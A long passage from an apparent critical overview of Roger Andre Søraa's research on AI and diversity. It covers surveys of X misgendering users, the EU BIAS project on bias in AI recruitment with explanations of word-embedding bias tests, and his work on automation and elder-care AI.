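The team expected Twitter to misgender gay men more often than straight men, because of the stereotype of gay men as feminine. Twitter misgendered six of 24 gay men and two of 25 straight men, and the article calls the hypothesis confirmed. That claim is too strong for groups this small, because a standard significance test (Fisher's exact) gives a p-value of about 0.14, so the difference could easily be chance. The article also says that Twitter misgendered every non-binary respondent, but its table shows three out of four.

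Another problem is that 15 percent of respondents said they had told Twitter their gender, and 61 percent didn't know whether they had, so some of the "correct guesses" were information users had supplied. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and call the survey a pilot. It still achieves its main purpose, which was to show that Twitter got some users' gender wrong.

The second survey was much larger. For *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (2025), Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues recruited X users through the research panel Prolific in November 2023 and kept 1,553 valid responses (the abstract gives 1,523). About 61 percent of respondents were in Europe and 28 percent in Africa. The team measured errors only among the about 720 people who had not reported giving X a gender when they registered. *Misgendering algorithms*, the team's 2026 article, reports error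 rates from the same survey, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

| Users who said their assigned gender was wrong | May 2020 survey | November 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19% | 10% |
| Women | 18% | 13% |
| Men | 16% | 7% |
| Straight | 13% | 5% |
| Not straight | 28% | 18% |

The team recruited respondents for the two surveys so differently that the fall from 19 to 10 percent does not show that the algorithm improved. The gaps between groups within the second survey are more reliable, especially the one between straight and other users. The gap between women and men was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

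The largest gap was between cisgender users, 6 percent of whom reported an error, and those the article classes as non-cisgender, 40 percent of whom did. When the team put sex, sexual orientation and gender expression into one statistical model, only gender expression still had a clear effect. The odds of a correct label were about one seventh as high for people whose expression did not conform to cisgender norms. This changes how the 2021 findings might be read, since the algorithm may be responding less to whether someone is gay than to whether they present themselves as a typical man or woman.

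The survey also asked whether Twitter should assume a user's gender. About a quarter of respondents were neutral, and roughly three quarters of the rest disagreed. Misgendered users had 37 percent lower odds than other users of giving a more favourable answer. Their odds were 68 percent lower when asked how they felt about being unable to remove their gender. People whom Twitter had labelled correctly were mostly fine with the practice.

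Some respondents complained about privacy ("Seems like profiling") or were surprised that X assigned a gender at all. The article also concludes that misgendering does tangible harm, but the comments it quotes as evidence come mostly from people imagining how someone else would feel. One wrote "I'm not transgender so this doesn't bother me" before adding that it could hurt a trans person. Such comments are good evidence that users disapprove, but weaker evidence of how much distress the label causes. In 2021 the researchers had suggested interviewing misgendered users about how it affects their lives, which would still be worth doing.

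### Better guesses or none

If the problem is wrong guesses about gender, companies could try to make better ones. In *Fairness Through Feedback*, Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) accept that systems that guess gender often rely on visible features that at best correlate with sex, but they propose using feedback from users to improve them. This is reasonable, since most users in the second survey had a correct label and many didn't mind having one.

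In 2020 Twitter labelled a non-binary writer for Inverse as female. A system that chooses only between male and female would have been wrong either way, even with more training data. Adding a third category wouldn't solve this, according to Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, who studied gender in facial recognition. The Root quoted him as saying that non-binary people "look like any other people", so the system has nothing to recognise them by.

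Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen, Søraa and Custers had already argued in 2021 that platforms should ask users their gender and, if users decline to answer, should not infer it without consent. The 2025 article goes further and suggests that regulators consider banning gender classification in some contexts. It argues that transparency is not enough, because telling non-binary users that they have a binary label does little for them. It also says that X is unlikely to change.

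It is better for platforms to ask users their gender than to guess it. A user who corrects a wrong guess has to tell the platform their gender anyway, and only users who know about the guess can correct it. On X's desktop site, finding the gender label took five steps and a password, and the researchers found no way to see it in the mobile app. More accurate guesses would not solve the privacy problem, since a correct guess can still reveal something that a person chose not to disclose.

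If a platform doesn't guess its users' gender, it can't easily check whether, say, its job adverts reach women as often as men. But it could ask a sample of volunteers their gender, as the team did when it found that X misgendered women more often.

### AI for Diversity

Søraa's *AI for Diversity* (2023), a short book for non-specialists, applies this way of thinking to AI more widely. He argues that AI can include or exclude people depending on how its data is selected and how it is trained and used, and that without critical scrutiny the results can be sexist, racist, homophobic, transphobic, ageist or ableist.

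The first chapter opens the "black box" of AI, a system whose workings its users can't see. The second is about sexism, people's expectations of gendered AI, and performativity, the idea that people make gender by acting it out. The third is about what happens to people who don't fit a choice between male and female. The fourth covers race, including the problems of recognition systems, and the fifth covers bodies, including health, ageing and disability. The sixth deals with class through work, education and sustainability. The last is about intersectionality and responsible AI.

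He recommends that people examine AI systems critically and consider diversity when they design and use them. This is sensible but general, and the advice to ask users their gender would be more specific guidance for a developer. Ashley Shew of Virginia Tech considers the sections on gender and queering AI particularly strong, though she wrote this in an endorsement for the publisher, not an independent review.

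The book gives each kind of disadvantage its own chapter, which makes it easier for newcomers but leaves the question of how they combine until the end. The surveys have a similar gap. The 2025 article says that intersectionality may make misgendering worse, but its model includes sex, orientation and gender expression only as separate effects, so it can't show whether a combination has an effect of its own. Only 86 of the people in the error analysis were non-cisgender, so dividing them by sex and orientation would leave very small groups.

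## AI in hiring, work and elder care, 2019 to 2026

From November 2022 to October 2026, Søraa led BIAS, an EU-funded project on how AI can discriminate in recruitment and at work, and how to prevent it. An error such as misjudging someone's gender may only bring them the wrong adverts on social media, but in hiring it can prevent them from getting an interview.

### The BIAS project

BIAS had nine partner organisations, including NTNU, which coordinated the project. Leiden University surveyed workers and assessed how trustworthy the project's AI was, and Bern University of Applied Sciences studied bias in language technology. The others were the University of Iceland, Smart Venice, LOBA, Crowdhelix, Digiotouch and Farplas, a Turkish automotive company. Søraa's KULT colleague Siri Øyslebø Sørensen (2024) said that more than 40 people worked on the project in *Hvilken rolle kan KI spille når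 mangfold er målet* (roughly "What role can AI play when diversity is the goal"), a talk at a Norwegian government seminar.

Sørensen and Søraa both put the budget at €4.2 million, but NTNU announced a grant of €4.7 million, and Ufuk Avrupa, a Turkish website on EU research funding, gives about €3.8 million. The lowest figure may leave out Switzerland's own funding for the Bern team.

The researchers combined software development with interviews, observation and training courses. In an online lecture, *Using AI to promote equity in the job market* (2025), Søraa began with discrimination by people. In one Italian study he cited, employers replied to 14.5 percent of applications from Italian men, 9.2 percent from Italian women and 3.9 percent from first-generation Moroccan immigrant women. In a Belgian study, the younger of two applicants was on average 64 percent more likely to get an interview.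 An AI system that learns from past hiring can also learn to discriminate, but the alternative is often a biased recruiter.

### From training text to shortlist

To compare the meanings of words, software represents each word as a list of numbers, called a *word embedding*. A program learns these numbers from large amounts of text, and words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. "Cat" is close to "dog" and far from "thunderstorm". To compare two words, the program treats their lists as arrows and calculates the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

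Stereotypes get into the numbers in the same way. If the text mostly mentions programmers alongside men, "programmer" will end up closer to "he" than to "she", even though nobody wrote a rule to make it so.

Suppose a company ranks applicants by how closely their CVs match its advert for a programmer. Real embeddings contain several hundred numbers, but this example uses three invented ones, for programming, sales and gender, with a positive gender number meaning male. The advert doesn't mention gender, but the word "programmer" gives it a 1 for gender. Applicant A has exactly the right experience and captained a women's chess club. Applicant B has the same programming experience, some irrelevant sales experience, and captained a men's chess club.

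| | Programming | Sales | Gender | Match with advert | Match ignoring gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advert | 4 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Applicant A | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Applicant B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A is the better match for the job, but B scores higher. If the company only considers applicants who score above 0.9, no recruiter will read A's CV.

The chess club example comes from a real case Søraa described in the lecture. Amazon trained a recruiting system on ten years of its own data, in a male-dominated industry, and the system marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The bias came from the company's records rather than from language in general. BIAS also worked with case-based reasoning, a method that judges a new case by similar old ones. This method could have the same problem, because the old cases may include unfair decisions.

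Ignoring one column fixes the ranking in the table, but real embeddings spread information about gender over many numbers, so there is no single column to ignore. Deleting names from applications isn't enough either. Søraa warned that AI may pick up patterns in an anonymised letter that people don't see, and researchers have trained language models to infer a writer's gender quite accurately from text that never mentions it.

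### Why English tests fail in other languages

Most research on such bias is about English. *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings* (Puttick, Ikae and colleagues, 2025), which Søraa co-wrote with six others, covers research on other languages and includes language models as well as word embeddings. The team, which included computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists, searched for work on 51 languages with official status in Europe, read 35 papers in full and kept 32. German appeared in 16 of these and Spanish in 15, but Norwegian in only one. Icelandic and Estonian, which BIAS also worked on, don't appear in the review's list.

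Fifteen papers used versions of the Word-Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Psychologists measure implicit bias by how quickly people connect, for example, men with careers. WEAT replaces reaction time with the similarity between words. It needs two lists of words for the groups, such as male words X and female words Y, and two for the stereotype, such as career words A and family words B. Each word w in X and Y gets a score:

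s(w) = average similarity of w to A − average similarity of w to B

If "man" has an average similarity of 0.5 to the career words and 0.3 to the family words, it scores 0.2. The overall result is:

effect size = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s across both lists

A positive effect size means the male words are more closely associated with careers, relative to family, than the female words are. To check whether this could be due to chance, researchers repeatedly split all these words at random into two equal groups and count how often the difference between the groups is larger than the original one.

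Nine papers used methods related to DirectBias. In DirectBias, researchers take pairs of words such as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she", subtract the numbers that represent one word from those that represent the other, and find the main direction in which the pairs differ. They then measure how far the words for occupations lie along this direction. The total shows how gendered the occupations are, but not whether the bias fits a stereotype, because it would be the same if "nurse" leaned equally far towards men instead of women.

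Translating the word lists is often not enough. Some versions of WEAT use American first names, which are poorly suited to testing for Swiss or Spanish prejudice. The German word *sie* can mean "she" or "they", so several researchers removed pronouns from their lists. Grammatical gender is a more serious problem. Nouns of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar embeddings, and many French words for mathematics and science are feminine. This makes their embeddings more similar to those of the female words, so the test can underestimate bias. One team working in Spanish replaced *ciencia* ("science") with the adjectives *científico* and *científica* to balance the masculine and feminine forms.

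DirectBias can also give misleading results. A study of eight languages found that "husband" leaned female in all of them, perhaps because people often mention husbands when writing about wives. This suggests that the test partly measures which words occur together, not only what they mean.

The papers also covered few types of discrimination. Gender came up in 31 of the 32, disability in three and age in two, and hardly any considered combinations of disadvantages. The neglect of age is a large gap for hiring, given results like the Belgian one.

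A more basic problem for recruitment is that these tests measure associations inside a model, not decisions about applicants. Puttick and colleagues report that the two don't always correlate strongly, so a model could do well on WEAT and still rank applicants unfairly. Only one of the 32 papers looked at bias in a practical task. Researchers also can't examine the embeddings of many newer models, so they have to test their output instead.

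The Bern team published software for such tests, which Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues (2024) describe in *The BIAS Detection Framework*. The project sensibly held workshops in the partner countries to find out which stereotypes to test for, instead of just translating American lists. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, a separate review by Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), supports the choice of subject, since it concludes that multilingual models have the same social bias as models that process English.

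### Recruiters and job seekers

By May 2025 the BIAS researchers had done more than 200 in-depth interviews and ten long-term company visits, according to Søraa. *Mitigating Diversity Biases of AI in the Labor Market*, on the EU's research website CORDIS, sets out the original plan to interview 365 people. The long-term visits took place in Iceland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Türkiye.

In Italy, the fieldwork lasted three months and involved 58 people. It covered a head-hunting company that used AI to rank and summarise CVs, and the personnel department of a non-governmental organisation that used AI to write evaluations of candidates. Recruiters knew that both people and AI could be biased. They supervised the software as much as they could and believed that people should do the interviews. They also trusted their gut feeling, which can reflect experience but can also favour applicants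 who resemble the recruiter.

One recruiter discovered his own prejudice when the AI ranked a graduate of an online university first. Søraa used this as an example of AI making recruitment fairer. It may be one, but the story doesn't show that the graduate was the best candidate. When a recruiter changes his mind because of a ranking, an observer would find it hard to tell whether he has overcome a prejudice or is trusting the software too much.

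Other case studies followed Chinese job seekers in Norway and the Netherlands. Their main difficulties were language and work visas. Some also ran into national security rules, which the researchers found hard to classify as discrimination. The job seekers could only guess whether a company was using AI on their applications. They used AI themselves, which the researchers interpreted as resistance to its use by large companies.

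The project's survey shows how common this uncertainty is. *Transparency in the datafied workplace* (2026), which Rigotti, Alves Fernandes and colleagues wrote without Søraa, analyses 4,024 responses they collected in November 2023 from the EU and four other countries. About 46 percent of respondents said they had been told when they were dealing with AI, 27 percent said they hadn't, and 27 percent didn't remember. The published percentages imply that about 54 percent of those who had encountered AI only at work remembered being told, compared with about 22 percent of those who had encountered it only in recruitment.

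The true figures are probably lower, since people who never found out they were dealing with AI couldn't report it. The sample also isn't representative, because the team deliberately recruited more young and highly educated people. 86 percent of respondents were under 40.

Recruitment systems included questions on more topics than workplace systems did, especially sensitive topics. People who considered themselves part of a minority reported more questions, which could mean that the systems treated them differently or that they noticed and remembered such questions better. The sensitive topics include gender, which isn't one of the special categories in the EU's data protection law but accounts for nearly half of the sensitive questions that people reported.

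The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems used to recruit and manage workers as high-risk, and imposes transparency duties on their developers and employers. Rigotti and colleagues doubt that disclosure alone will protect applicants, who have little power to object. Only 19 percent of the respondents who had been informed about AI had learned that they could object to fully automated processing.

### What counts as fair

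The project's main software was the Debiaser, a prototype for finding and reducing bias in recruitment tools. It checks texts such as job descriptions and CVs, according to SwissCore's *Fighting Bias in AI Tools for Recruitment*. To build it, the team had to decide what a fair result would be. Søraa explained that they wanted individual fairness, where the system treats similar candidates similarly, as well as fair treatment of minority groups. He added that the meaning of "similar" depends on the business and what it uses the system for.

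This leaves the employer with the hardest decision, which is whether two applicants count as similar. Suppose they have the same qualifications, but one spent three years at home with children. They are similar only if the company ignores career breaks. The Debiaser could apply either rule consistently, but counting career breaks would disadvantage many more women than ignoring them.

Søraa is fairly optimistic about AI in hiring. He thinks developers can train it to ignore irrelevant characteristics, and he suggested using it to write more inclusive job adverts. Participants in one workshop proposed that AI could draft feedback for every rejected candidate, which would be useful in Italy, where applicants often hear nothing. But AI reproduces the patterns in its training data, so Søraa argues that "human supervision will always remain important". That supervision would have to include the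 applicants the software rejects, because a recruiter who checks only the shortlist would not see who was missing.

According to the CORDIS report on the period to April 2025, the most significant results were expected later in the project. The report described no test of whether the Debiaser changes whom employers choose. Crowdhelix's *Tackling Bias in AI Recruitment* later announced a free online course and a live demonstration, set for June 2026, of a prototype recruitment platform that uses AI agents. The project held its closing conference in Leiden that September. A demonstration can show that the software runs, but to find out whether it makes hiring fairer, researchers would need to give recruiters the same applications with and without the Debiaser and compare their shortlists.

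Visitors to the *Hiring Black Box*, an installation at a 2024 conference on science and technology studies, made a similar comparison by choosing between job candidates and then checking their choices against an AI's. Søraa, Nienke Bruijning, Jin Kristian Hurum and Frida Englund Sandvik also presented it as an exhibition in 2025, according to NTNU's *Roger Andre Søraa*. A visitor who disagrees with the AI still doesn't know which of them is biased, if either, but having to choose first makes it harder for visitors to assume that their own judgement is neutral.

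### Automation at work

Søraa also studied how AI and other technologies change jobs people already have. The AUTOWORK project, which began in 2019, examined automation in construction, health care, and sales and services. According to NTNU's *DigiKULT*, the project chose these sectors based on how much automation was likely to affect them. Its leader was Håkon Fyhn, who had worked with Søraa on the carpenter studies, and Monash University in Australia was a partner.

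In 2025 the project published reports on future scenarios for health care and for sales and services. Scenarios suit the subject because forecasts of automation can be badly wrong, as Fyhn and Søraa's study of carpenters had suggested. In 2026 the project published advisory reports for policymakers on the same two sectors, and a third that also covered building. Søraa co-wrote all five reports. He and his colleagues also made a film, *AUTOWORK – the future of work*.

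### Vulnerability and AI in home care

Søraa's newest large project, AMICA (2026–2029), returns to the care of older people at home, studying the use of AI in Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Wenqian Xu of Lund University leads the project, Søraa leads one of its work packages, and the Nordic research funder NordForsk pays for it. The researchers plan to examine how regulations describe AI, ageing and care, and how the people leading innovation think about users' needs and worst-case scenarios. They will also ask older people how they experience the technology, and ask care workers how they respond to it.

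Its central idea is "vulnerability intersections", a framework that Xu, Søraa and seven colleagues set out in a 2026 article in *The Gerontologist*. The framework looks at how life history, social identity and changing circumstances combine to make someone vulnerable, rather than treating old people as vulnerable simply because of their age. This extends intersectionality to things that can change from one year to the next.

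"Luka", for example, had no close family to help during the trial of the flowerpot robot Tessa. A municipality that considered only age and diagnosis would have put Luka in the same category as people whose families checked the sensors every day. The framework would be more useful to municipalities if it could also predict who will have trouble with a new system. AMICA's interviews could provide some evidence on that, especially if the researchers return to the same people as their circumstances change.

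Søraa is also involved in two NTNU projects on health services. DigiFrailCare is about using digital health data to improve care for frail older people, and Hybrid Care is about future services for people with chronic illnesses.

### Present role

Søraa was a professor by October 2024, when Sørensen introduced him as one in her talk. He leads DigiKULT, KULT's research group on digitalisation and AI in society. One of its projects, AImagine, studies how fictional robots and AI prepare the way for real ones. He had made a similar argument about manga in his master's thesis.

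He also leads SoMaT (2023–2028) with Marius Korsnes. It covers sustainability, digitalisation and diversity in Norway and East Asia, and has run graduate schools in Tokyo, Seoul and Beijing and a PhD school in Trondheim. He coordinates NTNU's part in DIGIT, a Norwegian research school for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers who study digitalisation.

He teaches courses on digital cultures, research methods, health technology and critical perspectives on AI. According to NTNU, he has supervised more than 30 master's and doctoral students. His current doctoral students include Shan Wang, who studies bias and fairness in hiring; Hurum, who studies AI in health care; and Sandvik, who studies AI in education from the perspective of class.

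Several of his books are for students. He and Kristine Ask wrote a Norwegian textbook on digitalisation in 2021 and published *Digitalization and Social Change*, an English-language guide to thinking critically about the subject, in 2023. *Teknologiforståelse i helseprofesjonene* (roughly "Understanding technology in the health professions", 2026), with Aud Uhlen Obstfelder and Randi Stokke, is for future health workers. He and four colleagues produced the anthology *Humanities Perspectives on AI* (2026) and wrote its first chapter, "Beyond the Hype".
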